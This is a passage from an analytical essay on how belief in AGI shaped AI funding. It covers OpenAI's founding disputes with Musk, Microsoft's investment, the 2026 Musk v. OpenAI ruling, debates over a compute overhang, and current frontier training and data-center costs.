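| An overnight experiment could produce AGI, given the right algorithm | 2021, with the algorithm two to four years later | Depends on the definition of AGI |

Sutskever was right that compute mattered enormously, but he was too optimistic about dates. Almost every item on the list was wrong as of July 2020, though several of the predicted abilities arrived later as companies trained larger models. Someone who stopped listening in 2020 would have been reasonable but mistaken. Sutskever also expected AGI to emerge from programs competing in simulated worlds, whereas most of the later progress came from models trained on text.

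The error about hardware matters most for the cost. Improving tenfold every year for five years would be a 100,000-fold improvement, but Nvidia's specifications suggest that its leading data center chip became roughly eight times faster at this kind of arithmetic between 2017 and 2022. If the $10 billion estimate assumed the faster rate, it was bound to be too low, and laboratories had to buy more chips to make up the difference.

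Michael Wetter, who leads corporate development at Microsoft, testified in 2026 that the company's spending on OpenAI would pass $100 billion by that June, according to GeekWire. That is ten times what Sutskever thought the hardware for AGI would cost, although much of the money went to serving customers rather than building AGI.

### Who would control the company?

Donors were unlikely to give billions, so in the summer of 2017 the founders and Musk agreed that OpenAI needed a for-profit arm. Musk had already suggested an ordinary company with a parallel nonprofit in November 2015, and a year later he told colleagues that the nonprofit form might have been a mistake because it lacked urgency. In July 2017 he forwarded an article about China's AI plans as a possible further reason to change course. Brockman agreed, and proposed a for-profit company from 2018 and a government project at an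 unspecified date.

The founders could not agree on who would own the company. In August, Musk rejected an equal four-way split with Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*. Shivon Zilis, who acted as a go-between, told him that Brockman and Sutskever would accept him having more control if he also spent more time on the company, but that they insisted on an ironclad agreement that no one person would have absolute control of AGI. Musk called this very annoying and told her to encourage them to start their own company.

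By September they had made large concessions. Brockman and Sutskever proposed giving Musk 51.2% of the shares and the other three founders about 11% each. Musk also wanted to appoint four directors, against three for the other founders, and wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company". He said this would change quickly as the board grew to 12 or 16 members, leaving him with about a quarter of the votes. OpenAI says he also told the others that he needed to accumulate $80 billion for a city on Mars.

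On September 20 Brockman and Sutskever told Musk that they no longer believed he would give up control. He had said he hated being a chief executive, but insisted on the title so that everyone would know he was in charge. They wrote that OpenAI existed to avoid an "AGI dictatorship". They shared his fear that Hassabis might create one, but said it made no sense to build a structure that would let Musk do the same. They also wrote that they did not understand why Altman wanted to be chief executive so badly, and asked whether AGI was really his main motivation.

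In the same email, Brockman and Sutskever admitted that they had nearly accepted Musk's terms because they were focused on a financial return two or three years away. They had also avoided thinking about what success would mean, because it seemed hubristic. Their growing belief in AGI made Musk's terms harder to accept. A 51% stake was an ordinary business matter if OpenAI was probably going to fail, but if the company built AGI, that stake might be worth more than any fortune.

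Musk answered nine minutes later that he had had enough and would not fund OpenAI until the founders firmly committed to staying. Altman replied that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit. Musk had already stopped his main donations. His wealth manager, Jared Birchall, had withheld the usual quarterly $5 million in August and asked whether to keep withholding it, and Musk said yes. This timing supports OpenAI's claim that Musk withheld money during the negotiations, though it does not prove that he did so to win them. He kept helping to pay the rent on OpenAI's building until 2020.

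### Tesla, a coin offering and an appetite to invest

Over the winter the founders considered an initial coin offering, in which an organization sells new digital tokens to the public. Musk had considered one too, but in January 2018 he refused to support the idea because he expected OpenAI to lose its credibility if it held one. He preferred to attach OpenAI to Tesla, his car company. OpenAI says this would have given it a budget of $1 billion right away.

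Andrej Karpathy, a researcher whom Musk had hired away from OpenAI to Tesla, made the case for this plan in an email. He wrote that OpenAI was burning cash and could not raise enough to compete seriously with Google. If it kept publishing its research, it might be helping Google for free, since Google could copy any advance and run it at a larger scale. Karpathy thought Tesla could pay for AGI by selling self-driving cars, and he saw no other way to raise enough money within a decade. Musk forwarded the email to Sutskever and Brockman and told them that Karpathy was right. Musk thought that even with Tesla, the chance of counterbalancing Google was small but not zero.

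So Musk had accepted Sutskever's case for compute, and it had turned him against OpenAI. Evidence that AGI requires enormous clusters may make it seem more likely that somebody can build AGI, but less likely that a laboratory unable to afford the clusters will be the one to do it. Brockman testified in 2026 that Musk's engagement "depended directly on how likely he thought it was we'd succeed" (Lopatto, 2026).

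OpenAI's staff did not want to work at Tesla, and Musk left the board in February 2018. That December he wrote that without a dramatic change, OpenAI's chance of being relevant next to DeepMind and Google was "0%. Not 1%." He said even several hundred million dollars would not be enough, because the project needed billions a year immediately. The estimated cost had risen from $35 million a year to at least fifty times that in under three years.

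Brockman was more hopeful about money. After talking to possible backers, he told Musk on January 31, 2018 that he and Sutskever could convince reputable people that AGI might happen within ten years. He said those people had some interest in donating and a "very large appetite" to invest.

If this is right, disbelief was no longer the founders' main obstacle. The same people, with the same estimate of *p*, would pay more if they could keep part of *V*. A donor gets only the satisfaction of helping humanity, while an investor can also make a profit. Brockman was trying to keep Musk involved when he wrote this, so he had reason to exaggerate the enthusiasm. But in the same email he wrote that OpenAI should try its best to remain a nonprofit because its duty was to humanity. The finding is more credible because it did not favor the outcome he said he wanted.

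Some donors preferred OpenAI as a nonprofit, but nobody was offering it billions on those terms. Zilis had reported in September that Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy disliked the move to a for-profit and might give more if OpenAI abandoned it.

### The capped-profit company

The founders settled on a compromise, which OpenAI announced in March 2019. A new company, OpenAI LP, could take investors' money and pay them a return up to a fixed limit, which was 100 times their investment for the first investors. Anything above the limit would belong to the nonprofit, whose board would control the company.

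A cap changes the funding condition. Suppose success pays an investor *k* times the stake and failure pays nothing. A risk-neutral investor then pays only if

*p* > 1/*k*.

With *k* at 100, the investor must believe the chance of success is better than 1%. Without a cap, someone who put the chance at 0.1% might still invest if they imagined a prize 10,000 times their stake. The cap therefore discourages bets on a tiny chance of unlimited wealth, though anyone with a moderate belief in AGI could still hope for a fortune.

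Altman had sent Musk the terms in August 2018, with a warning at the top that investors could lose everything and should view the investment "in the spirit of a donation". The document also said that nobody could know what role money would play after AGI. Altman said he would take no equity because he was not doing it for the money. Birchall called it a "pretty plain vanilla" for-profit structure and thought it would be hard to persuade anyone that investors were not focused on their returns.

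Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, testified that he learned over dinner later in 2018 that OpenAI was trying to raise $500 million. According to GeekWire, Microsoft's $1 billion later made up 85% of what OpenAI's partners had contributed. This implies that everyone else had put in about $176 million, which is still more than all the donations to the nonprofit through 2021. Brockman had been right that people would rather invest than donate, but only Microsoft's appetite for investing could fairly be called "very large".

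### Why Microsoft refused and then agreed

Microsoft's executives saw the same Dota results as Musk and were much less impressed. In August 2017 Altman asked Satya Nadella, the chief executive, for more computing, worth about $300 million at list prices, to take on the full five-player game, and promised major breakthroughs. Windows Central reports that Jason Zander, who ran Microsoft's cloud business, Azure, calculated that the deal would have to bring in more than $500 million of extra revenue to make sense. Microsoft turned down the request, and OpenAI took the project to Google.

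Sherwood News' *Emails show Microsoft wasn't impressed by OpenAI's early work* (2026) quotes Microsoft's internal discussion, which ran into January 2018. Nadella could not tell what research OpenAI was doing or how it would help Microsoft, although he had heard that Musk was telling everyone about imminent AGI breakthroughs. Harry Shum, who led AI research, had visited OpenAI a year earlier and seen no sign of any. Eric Horvitz, the chief scientist, suspected that OpenAI wanted to crush human players because Musk wanted to show why people should fear AI. The main argument for paying was that OpenAI might otherwise go to Amazon and speak badly of Azure.

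Eighteen months later Microsoft invested $1 billion. Scott had looked into how Google trained its models and "got very, very worried". In June 2019 he sent an email to Nadella and Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, saying that Microsoft was several years behind its competitors in the scale of its machine learning, according to Fortune (2024). Nadella forwarded the email to Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, to explain why he wanted the deal.

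Microsoft's executives had reasons to back OpenAI that didn't require believing AGI was ten years away. Scott and Hood told the board that building AI in-house, as Gates would have preferred, would be slow and risky because Microsoft lacked the experience and talent. Scott also wanted a customer that would push Azure hard enough to show what infrastructure Microsoft needed to build, an advantage Google already had. Nadella testified that he and Scott had come to see OpenAI's work on large language models as more promising than the alternatives.

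The offer was also better than in 2017, when Altman had wanted a huge discount and had little but publicity to give in return. This time, Microsoft would get exclusive rights to supply OpenAI's cloud computing, a license to use its technology commercially, and a capped share of any profits. Hood pointed out that the cap exceeded the value of 90% of public companies, so it was neither very restrictive nor very altruistic. If OpenAI succeeded, she expected Microsoft to earn far more from Azure than from the investment.

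Microsoft's funding also let it veto a merger or a change in OpenAI's structure, because major decisions needed approval from the partners who had contributed most of the capital. The founders agreed to this two years after refusing to give Musk control in return for funding. The veto was a weaker form of control, since Microsoft had no board seat and could block decisions but not make them. Wetter testified that Microsoft had never refused a request.

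### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk sued in 2024, arguing that Altman and Brockman had taken his donations to a charity and then turned the charity into a business that enriched them. He accused Microsoft of helping them. He sought up to $134 billion, Altman's removal from the board, and an end to the for-profit structure.

On May 18, 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, a nine-member jury in Oakland unanimously found that Musk had sued too late, according to the public radio station WMOT (2026). The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the case under the statute of limitations. The cut-off dates for the three claims ran from August 2021 to August 2022, according to The American Bazaar. Musk sued more than five years after Altman sent him the terms of the for-profit company.

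Because of this finding, the jury never decided whether the founders had betrayed a charity or whether Microsoft had helped them. It also did not consider OpenAI's defense that Musk had acted in bad faith by hiring away its staff for a rival effort, Law360 reports. Musk called the verdict a technicality and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, according to The Decoder (2026). Gonzalez Rogers suggested that an appeal would be difficult because the timing was a question of fact and the jury had substantial evidence for its answer. She said she had been ready to dismiss the case on the spot, according to Fortune (2026).

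The testimony was more informative about the founders' motives than the verdict. Altman told the court that the founders felt no single person should control AGI, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). This matches what Brockman and Sutskever wrote in 2017, when none of them could have been preparing for this trial.

In his 2017 journal, Brockman asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He testified that his stake was now worth almost $30 billion (Bloomberg Law, *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion*, 2026). He had also written that it would be "morally bankrupt" to convert OpenAI without Musk (Swift, *Diary of OpenAI co-founder threatens trouble in looming US trial against Musk*, 2026). Brockman told the jury that he had never promised Musk to keep OpenAI a nonprofit. The journal shows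 that he wanted to be rich, but he also worried privately about who should control AGI, and it would be a mistake to treat either motive as a cover for the other.

Nadella's evidence again showed fear of a competitor, which by then was Microsoft's own partner, OpenAI. In an April 2022 email, he worried that Microsoft would become the next IBM and OpenAI the next Microsoft. The Next Web's *Nadella feared Microsoft would become 'the next IBM.'* reports that Microsoft projected a return of $92 billion on its eventual $13 billion investment. Nadella told the court that the return could just as easily have been zero, according to GeekWire. If $92 billion and zero had been the only possible outcomes, the investment would have made sense to a risk-neutral backer who thought success at least 14% likely.

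Altman texted Musk in February 2023 that he didn't think OpenAI would have happened without him, according to messages Fortune (2026) published before the trial. Altman was asking Musk to stop attacking the company in public, so he had reason to flatter him. Musk apologized for being hurtful but replied that "the fate of civilization is at stake".

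## Did disbelief delay advanced AI, and did a few believers bring it forward?

Disbelief probably delayed large language models. Google could have paid for something like GPT-3 a year or two before OpenAI built it, but chose not to. After 2020, chip supply and engineering difficulty explain more of the delay than disbelief does. OpenAI's backers seem to have brought these models forward by at least several months and perhaps by years, but it is much harder to show that any one backer was irreplaceable.

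### What kind of evidence could answer this?

An overhang is a period in which people could already build a system but don't, because those who could pay for it don't believe in it. Its length is the time between when somebody first could have built the system and when somebody did. A backer's influence can be measured as the time between when the system was built and when somebody else would have built it if that backer had refused. Only the date the system was built is on record, so the other two dates have to be estimated.

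One way to judge whether disbelief delayed advanced AI is to compare what a system cost with what companies were already spending, and to see what firms with the same resources did instead. It also helps to know how quickly rivals caught up and what insiders think held their companies back. All of this evidence is imperfect, because rivals who catch up have usually seen that the system works, and insiders explaining how they lost a lead may choose the explanation that makes them look best.

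### Andy Jones's overhang argument

In July 2020, two months after OpenAI announced GPT-3, the researcher Andy Jones argued in *Are we in an AI overhang?* that the world was already in one. GPT-3's training compute had cost an estimated $5 million, and he guessed that labor had added $10 million. Google, Amazon and Microsoft were each spending about $20 billion a year on research and development and another $20 billion on capital expenditure, meaning long-lived assets such as data centers and chips. The total is $120 billion, which Jones rounded to $100 billion.

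A model trained with 100 times GPT-3's compute would cost $500 million at the same prices, or 0.5% of that total. Jones thought such a project entirely plausible even if it cost $1 billion or more. Waymo, the self-driving car company owned by Google's parent, was raising $2 billion at a time for a technology much further from making money.

Jones also suspected that the $5 million estimate for the compute was high. It assumed chips that cost $10,000 each and performed 30 trillion operations a second, or roughly $1,000 per petaflop/s-day. A $1,000 gaming card could in principle perform 125 trillion operations a second, which would reduce the price to $25 per petaflop/s-day. At that price, even the 100-fold model would cost about $9 million. He did not think anyone could get close to that price, because otherwise somebody would have built GPT-3 much sooner, but he considered it a useful lower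 bound.

He concluded that GPT-3 would lead companies like Google and Facebook to start projects 100 times larger, on timelines "measured in months". He thought executives only had to stop seeing language software as "cutesy blue-sky research" and start asking when it would turn a profit.

The funding condition makes his case look even stronger. If a $1 billion project might produce something worth $1 trillion, a risk-neutral backer should fund it when the chance of success is above 0.1%. When a reader suggested there might be a 30% chance that Google was right to hold back, another replied that it would be crazy not to spend a billion dollars on the 70% chance that it was wrong.

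But the $5 million covered only the final training run. In 2024, OpenAI used about ten times as much compute for research as for the final training runs of the models it released. At that ratio, Jones's project would have cost about $5 billion, or 5% of what the three companies spent in a year. They could still have afforded it, but it would have been too large for any executive to treat as a side project.

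### What could have stopped a larger model?

Jones listed several things other than money that might hold companies back, but he was not very worried about data. He calculated that a model with 1,000 times GPT-3's compute would need about 10 trillion tokens (the words and pieces of words that a language model processes), and the world's 130 million books alone contain more than that. Epoch AI has since estimated that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion words of unique text. There was enough text, although someone still had to collect and clean it.

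OpenAI's measurements suggested that the gains from scale might weaken at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days of training compute, less than three times what GPT-3 had used. Jones suspected that this limit came from testing on short passages of text, and he was right not to take it too seriously. By Epoch AI's estimate, OpenAI used more than 240,000 petaflop/s-days to train GPT-4, which was much better than GPT-3.

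Competition might also discourage investment. Patents don't protect trained models as they do drugs, so if several companies built similar models, their profits could fall towards zero. Jones thought the money from replacing human work would outweigh this risk. He also doubted that running costs would matter, since even a model 1,000 times larger would produce text at about $2 a page.

The physical constraints were more serious. OpenAI had needed the equivalent of about 500 chips running for a year, and Jones wasn't sure how hard it would be to connect 500,000. He expected that engineers could design around the problem, but that testing their designs might take more than a few months. GPT-3 could also consider only 2,048 tokens at once, and the computation required grew with the square of that number.

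Jones estimated that the chips for GPT-3 were worth about 1% of Nvidia's quarterly sales to data centers. Training a model with 100 times as much computation would therefore take 50,000 chips for a year, equal to a whole quarter's sales. Finishing in three months would take 200,000 chips, which would cost $2 billion and equal a full year's sales. Newer chips would have reduced these numbers, and Google had its own chips, TPUs. But several companies could not all have bought that much hardware at the same time. Jones himself listed good reasons to doubt his timeline, including that Nvidia would struggle to raise production within months.

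### Gwern on the courage of convictions

Google researchers invented the transformer, the network design behind GPT-3, in 2017. One reader of Jones's post asked why Google had not already trained such a model in secret. Gwern answered that Google and its subsidiary DeepMind had the people, hardware and budgets, but lacked "the courage of their convictions", which money could not buy. He said they did not believe in the scaling hypothesis as Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei did at OpenAI.

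In his account, the two laboratories had different reasons. Google Brain, Google's in-house AI group, was too practical to spend heavily on speculative work, and built large models mainly when it expected to use them in products like Google Translate. DeepMind, which held only the weak form of the hypothesis, was working out the brain's abilities one at a time, which might take another decade or two. It also worried little about competitors because it thought nobody could easily copy its talent and code. OpenAI could not beat DeepMind using DeepMind's approach, so it had little to lose by betting everything on scale.

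The strongest evidence that disbelief delayed advanced AI is that DeepMind had already paid for large amounts of computing, but for a different purpose. According to figures Gwern cites, AlphaGo Zero, its 2017 program for the board game Go, used 1,860 petaflop/s-days, about half as much as GPT-3. DeepMind was willing to buy that much compute for a game with a clear winner, but not to train a model to predict the next word on a web page.

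Gwern also describes a much older overhang. In 1998 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted that AI researchers would not get to use supercomputers, because their owners would keep them for prestigious work such as physics simulations. He expected that AI would have to wait until a machine costing about $1,000 was powerful enough. In 2012, AlexNet ran on a system that cost perhaps $1,500.

This pattern is easy to see in hindsight. The people who reserved supercomputers for physics also rejected many AI ideas that would have failed. Even Gwern, one of the scaling hypothesis's best-known advocates, had expected the gains from scale to start shrinking by the time models reached 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). GPT-3 had 175 billion, and he was surprised that it showed no such slowdown. An executive at Google could reasonably have had the same doubts.

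In late October 2020, Gwern observed that no other company had announced a comparable model even a tenth as large as GPT-3. But Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a 2022 study by Ben Cottier, dates a better model, DeepMind's Gopher, to December 2020. DeepMind must therefore have been working on Gopher at about the time Gwern was writing, but did not reveal it for another year.

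DeepMind could match GPT-3 quickly once it wanted to, as Gopher shows, but it had not necessarily come to share OpenAI's conviction. When DeepMind announced the model, Oriol Vinyals, who worked on it, told Fortune (2021) that the company did not think language or scale was "the only way to go" and saw them as part of a broader portfolio. By 2022 Gwern thought that both Google laboratories had moved enormously towards scaling. He wrote in a reply under Jones's post that their organization was probably now a bigger obstacle than disbelief.

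### What happened to Jones's forecast

Nine months after his post, Jones called it "pretty 'shrill'" and wrote that reality had "substantially undershot" his fears. He still thought somebody might reveal a model ten times larger than GPT-3 within 18 months of the original post, but that a 100-fold increase in that time was very unlikely. GPT-3 had led him to drop everything and move into AI safety, and he had wrongly assumed other people would react in much the same way. He still believed in the overhang, but convincing the people with the budgets was apparently much harder than he had thought, and he added that he was not unhappy about this.

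One reader worried that Gwern's answer under the post, in effect an essay on why other companies should compete with OpenAI, might convince those companies if it got much attention. Another replied that technology executives could easily think of this themselves. A third pointed out that carmakers could have had the same thought about electric cars at any time in the previous 15 years but had been slow to switch. If AI is similar, an overhang can last long after people have heard the argument for ending it, and a sudden surge of spending remains possible.

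Even the more modest forecast was slightly too high. Google's PaLM, announced in April 2022 after the 18 months had ended, used about eight times GPT-3's compute. The table lists later models, using Epoch AI's estimates.

| Model | Developer | Public debut | Training compute (operations) | Multiple of GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 1 |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 67 |
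| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 159 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 121 |
| Grok-3 | xAI | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 1,465 |

The first model with 100 times GPT-3's compute was therefore probably Gemini 1.0 Ultra, nearly three and a half years after Jones's post. Epoch AI labels its estimate of Gemini's compute low-precision. The estimate rests partly on the model's test scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. If it is too high by that much, Gemini used about 72 times GPT-3's compute. Llama 3.1 405B is the first model above 100 times for which Epoch AI has a high-precision estimate, so a model had certainly reached that level by July 2024.

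Gemini was at most slightly late, judging by Epoch AI's finding that the training compute of frontier models has grown four to five times a year. At that rate, a 100-fold increase takes about three years, and Gemini arrived three and a half years after GPT-3. Jones, however, assumed that compute doubled every 3.5 months, as it had seemed to before 2020. At that pace, the 100-fold model would have appeared in spring 2022, more than a year and a half before Gemini.

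If a large overhang had ended suddenly, it should have produced a jump, but growth was steady. We would also expect steady growth if each new model persuaded executives to pay for one a few times larger, so we can't tell from the growth rate alone whether slow persuasion or slow construction limited the pace.

### Disbelief, chips, engineering or caution?

OpenAI believed in scaling as firmly as anyone, yet it finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, more than two years after it announced GPT-3, with only about 67 times GPT-3's compute. This is rough evidence that conviction wasn't enough to build a model with 100 times GPT-3's compute in months. OpenAI had less money than Google, so Google might have moved faster if it had been as convinced, but it would have had to solve many of the same engineering problems.

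Google's co-founder Sergey Brin accepts much of the blame for what happened there. In a talk at Stanford (Brin, 2025, *Google Origins and AI Futures*), he said that the company "didn't take it all that seriously" after publishing the transformer paper and did not invest enough in scaling up compute. He also said that Google was too scared to release chatbots because they "say dumb things". Executives rarely volunteer that they misjudged the most important technology in their industry, so his account is more credible than most recollections.

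Brin's two explanations apply to different decisions. Fear of embarrassment can explain why Google didn't release something like ChatGPT first, but it doesn't directly explain decisions about training, because an unreleased model wouldn't embarrass the company. Caution could still have affected training indirectly, since a company that is afraid to sell a product has less reason to pay for a bigger version.

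Other insiders blame how Google was organized. David Luan led engineering at OpenAI and later led Google's work on large language models. In a 2024 podcast interview, Latent Space's *Why Google failed to make GPT-3*, he described an internal market in which Google Brain's researchers spent credits on chips. Anyone who wanted to run one giant job had to persuade 19 or 20 colleagues to give up their work. Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, had been talking about models with a trillion parameters since 2017. Luan says he woke up stressed every day while OpenAI was training GPT-3, because he assumed Shazeer would get there first. He thinks Google would have "destroyed" OpenAI if it had given Shazeer half of its TPU chips.

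Jeff Dean, who helped found Google Brain, told Latent Space in 2026 that he somewhat agreed. He had argued in a one-page memo that Google was being stupid to divide its chips and its best people among separate projects at Brain, DeepMind and elsewhere in its research division. The memo led the company to combine them in Gemini. The first Gemini Ultra probably passed Jones's 100-fold mark, so Google could evidently build such a model once it stopped dividing its resources.

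Google did have believers, which complicates Gwern's account. Dean had wanted to scale up neural networks since 2011, and his 1990 undergraduate thesis was about training them in parallel. Yet neither he nor Shazeer got one huge language project approved in time. A quota system suits a company that doesn't know which idea will win. Google kept its quota system until Dean's memo, which suggests that its leaders weren't yet convinced that scaling was that idea. The organizational explanation therefore partly describes how their disbelief worked in practice.

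DeepMind had a different obstacle, according to *Why didn't DeepMind build GPT3?* by Godwin (2023), a former employee. Godwin assumes that the laboratory had the skill and the money, but says its researchers built their reputations on papers in journals like Nature, and reviewers tend to reject work that is "just engineering". Nobody could say in advance what GPT-3 would have to do to count as a success, whereas Go had a champion to beat and protein folding had a known goal. OpenAI employed fewer people with elite academic careers in machine learning, and in 2019 it had yet to prove itself.

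Disbelief, including the kind built into quotas and career incentives, best explains why a model like GPT-3 didn't come sooner. By the end of 2017, Google had the transformer and AlphaGo Zero's computing budget, and it could easily spare 500 chips. Such a model might have been possible in 2018 or 2019. This estimate is rough because OpenAI learned a good deal from building GPT-2, and Google would have needed similar practice.

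The case that disbelief delayed advanced AI is weaker after 2020, when the next step required tens of thousands of chips and new ways of connecting them. According to Epoch AI, developers trained only two models with more than 10²³ operations in 2020, but released over 40 in 2023. Part of that increase came from new believers, and part from hardware and know-how that had not existed before. Brin argues that better algorithms have contributed more than scale over the past decade. If he is right, a GPT-3 scaled up 100-fold and released in 2021 would have been considerably worse than GPT-4.

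### Would somebody else have paid?

Even if OpenAI hastened the arrival of large language models, it does not follow that each of its backers did. Suppose these models would have come *D* years later without OpenAI, and let *f* again be the chance that the founders would have found the money elsewhere. A backer then brought the models forward by an expected

(1 − *f*)*D* years.

If *D* is two years, the backer made a difference of about ten weeks when *f* is 90% and 19 months when *f* is 20%.

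Seven months, the gap between GPT-3 and DeepMind's better model, Gopher, is closer to a minimum for *D* than to a best guess, because DeepMind knew about GPT-3 by then. Cottier found that publicity about GPT-3's abilities sped up the development of similar models. Gwern quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who wrote that the most important secret of the atomic bomb was that it could be built at all. Wiener thought that a scientist who knows a problem has an answer is already halfway to finding it. Even with GPT-3 to copy, Meta took 23 months to produce OPT-175B, an openly available equivalent.

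Moravec's idea that cheap hardware eventually makes patrons unnecessary also implies a rough maximum for the delay. Frontier training compute grew at least fourfold a year while its cost grew 2.4-fold, so each dollar bought about 1.7 times as much compute as the year before. At that rate, the $5 million that GPT-3 cost in 2020 would have fallen to less than $400,000 by 2025. Many universities and small companies could have paid that, and some would surely have tried. Baidu had already published an early paper on how performance improves with scale in 2017, so the idea was not OpenAI's alone. The total delay without OpenAI was therefore probably between seven months and five years.

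The case that Musk was indispensable rests on how few donors OpenAI had, and on Altman's flattering 2023 message that OpenAI would not have happened without him. Musk's name and $1 billion pledge probably also helped attract other donors and researchers, which would make his contribution larger than the $38 million he gave.

But Altman's message was about OpenAI, not GPT-3. Musk's main donations ended in 2017, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 after Microsoft had invested $1 billion. Without OpenAI, Sutskever might have stayed at Google, where he worked until 2015. Google had far more chips but, judging by Shazeer's experience, might not have let him use enough of them.

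Several backers can each truthfully say that an advance would not have happened without them, so their individual contributions cannot simply be added together. If OpenAI needed both Musk in 2015 and Microsoft in 2019, each brought GPT-3 forward by *D*, but together they also brought it forward by only *D*.

### DeepSeek

The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek is often cited as proof that no Silicon Valley backer was essential. Liang Wenfeng founded it in 2023 and funded it through High-Flyer, a hedge fund he co-founded that uses computer models to trade. In December 2024 DeepSeek released V3, a model that came close to the best American ones, and put the cost of the final training run at about $5.6 million. That figure excluded earlier research and experiments, and assumed the company rented its chips. Training V3 took about ten times as much compute as training GPT-3, but less than a sixth as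 much as training GPT-4.

DeepSeek shows that a backer with no connection to Musk, Altman or Microsoft could pay for a model near the frontier, at a price that thousands of rich people could afford. But it is weak evidence about who would have gone first, because its researchers started after ChatGPT had shown what large language models could do, and they built on years of published work, including Google's transformer. DeepSeek's backer, High-Flyer, had acquired about 10,000 advanced Nvidia chips before ChatGPT appeared. That is better evidence of independent conviction, but it is still ambiguous because a fund that trades by computer has other uses for the chips.

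DeepSeek depended on one wealthy believer, as OpenAI had at first. Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent were far richer than High-Flyer. Liang told the Chinese business publication 36Kr that venture capitalists were wary of funding research because they needed to sell their stakes and wanted products quickly. He could ignore those concerns because his own fund supplied the money.

Liang's case suggests that people willing to make this bet are rare, but not confined to California. It also suggests that they matter less once others have shown that it can work. Alibaba was already releasing strong open models by 2024, so if Liang had kept his money in the market, another Chinese company would probably have reached the same level before long.

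## What does frontier AI cost now, and who can pay for it?

As far as outsiders can tell, training one frontier model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which many billionaires could afford. Keeping a laboratory at the frontier costs tens of billions a year, and very few organizations can secure that much. Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, promised about half of the private money that OpenAI and Anthropic raised in 2026. Lenders and stock-market investors supply a growing part of the rest, and many of them can invest without having an opinion about AGI.

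### One training run

Dror Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses Epoch AI's data to track the cost of the most expensive training run to date. As of July 2026, that was still hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4's run. Grok 4's estimated cost of $490 million remains close to the top of the public estimates.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that training costs for recent language models grow 3.5 times a year and training compute grows five times a year. That cost growth is well above the 2.4 times a year that Cottier and colleagues found for 2016 to 2023. If costs had kept growing 3.5 times a year after Grok 4, the most expensive run of mid-2026 would have cost about $1.7 billion. No public estimate was that high, so growth may have slowed, or outsiders may be missing the largest runs.

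### The rest of the bill

Epoch AI has broken down the spending of Anthropic and two Chinese laboratories, MiniMax and Z.ai. The Chinese companies published detailed accounts when they went public in January 2026. The figures for Anthropic come from press reports of its own projections and are less certain.

| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
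| Compute for research and training | $4.1 billion | $142 million | $183 million |
| Compute for serving users | $2.7 billion | $38 million | $9 million |
| Staff | $2.9 billion, including other costs | $48 million | $72 million |
| Other costs | Included above | $86 million | $48 million |
| Total | $9.7 billion | $314 million | $312 million |
| Revenue | $4.5 billion | $53 million | $27 million |

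Research and training took the largest share at all three companies, between 42% and 59%. This work needs a backer because customers don't pay in advance for a model that doesn't exist yet. They do pay to use existing models, and Anthropic received $4.5 billion from its users, more than the $2.7 billion it spent on computers to serve them.

Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. OpenAI's spending has tripled each year, and Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to about $50 billion for 2026.

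Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after an operating profit of $974 million in the previous quarter. Half of its third-quarter costs were for computers rented at short notice, which cost much more than capacity reserved years ahead. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, quotes the company's explanation, which also mentions $2 billion of charges for matching employees' donations. The short-notice rentals show that a company can lose money by underestimating demand for its product, as well as by overestimating it.

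Companies that reserve capacity early pay for data centers long before anyone can use them. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt data center, which draws about as much power as a million American homes, costs $38 billion up front and another $0.9 billion a year to operate. It takes about two years to build. The largest known data center is SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, which has the computing power of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Meta expects its Hyperion site to have more than twice as much by January 2028.

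### Capital expenditure

Few laboratories could build on that scale alone. They rent most of their computers from hyperscalers, the companies that run the biggest cloud data centers. These companies' capital expenditure rose from $97 billion in 2020 to $416 billion in 2025 and $777 billion in 2026, according to Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*. Analysts expect about $1.1 trillion in 2027.

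Five companies expected to spend a total of up to $828 billion in 2026, according to *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Amazon expected to spend $220 billion, Google's parent Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion, Meta up to $145 billion and SpaceX up to $88 billion. Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft account for 72% of the total.

Some of this money pays for Amazon's warehouses and SpaceX's rockets rather than AI, and most of the AI spending supports uses other than frontier models. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-equipped frontier developers use a minority of the world's AI compute. The rest goes to running older models, recommending videos, placing advertisements and serving the cloud companies' other customers. The hyperscalers can therefore justify much of their spending without believing in AGI.

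However, they can no longer pay for all of it out of income. In the third quarter of 2026, all of the five except Microsoft spent more on buildings and equipment than their operations brought in. In the funding condition, a backer's wealth *W* limits what it can pay. For the richest companies in the world, *W* now depends partly on how much others will lend them.

Meta pays for its models with advertising income and debt, without raising a funding round. By mid-2026 it had committed to paying $279 billion in future data center rent, according to EMARKETER's *Big Tech's AI spending spree lives or dies on enterprise demand*. Three months earlier the figure had been $183 billion.

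### Who funds the laboratories?

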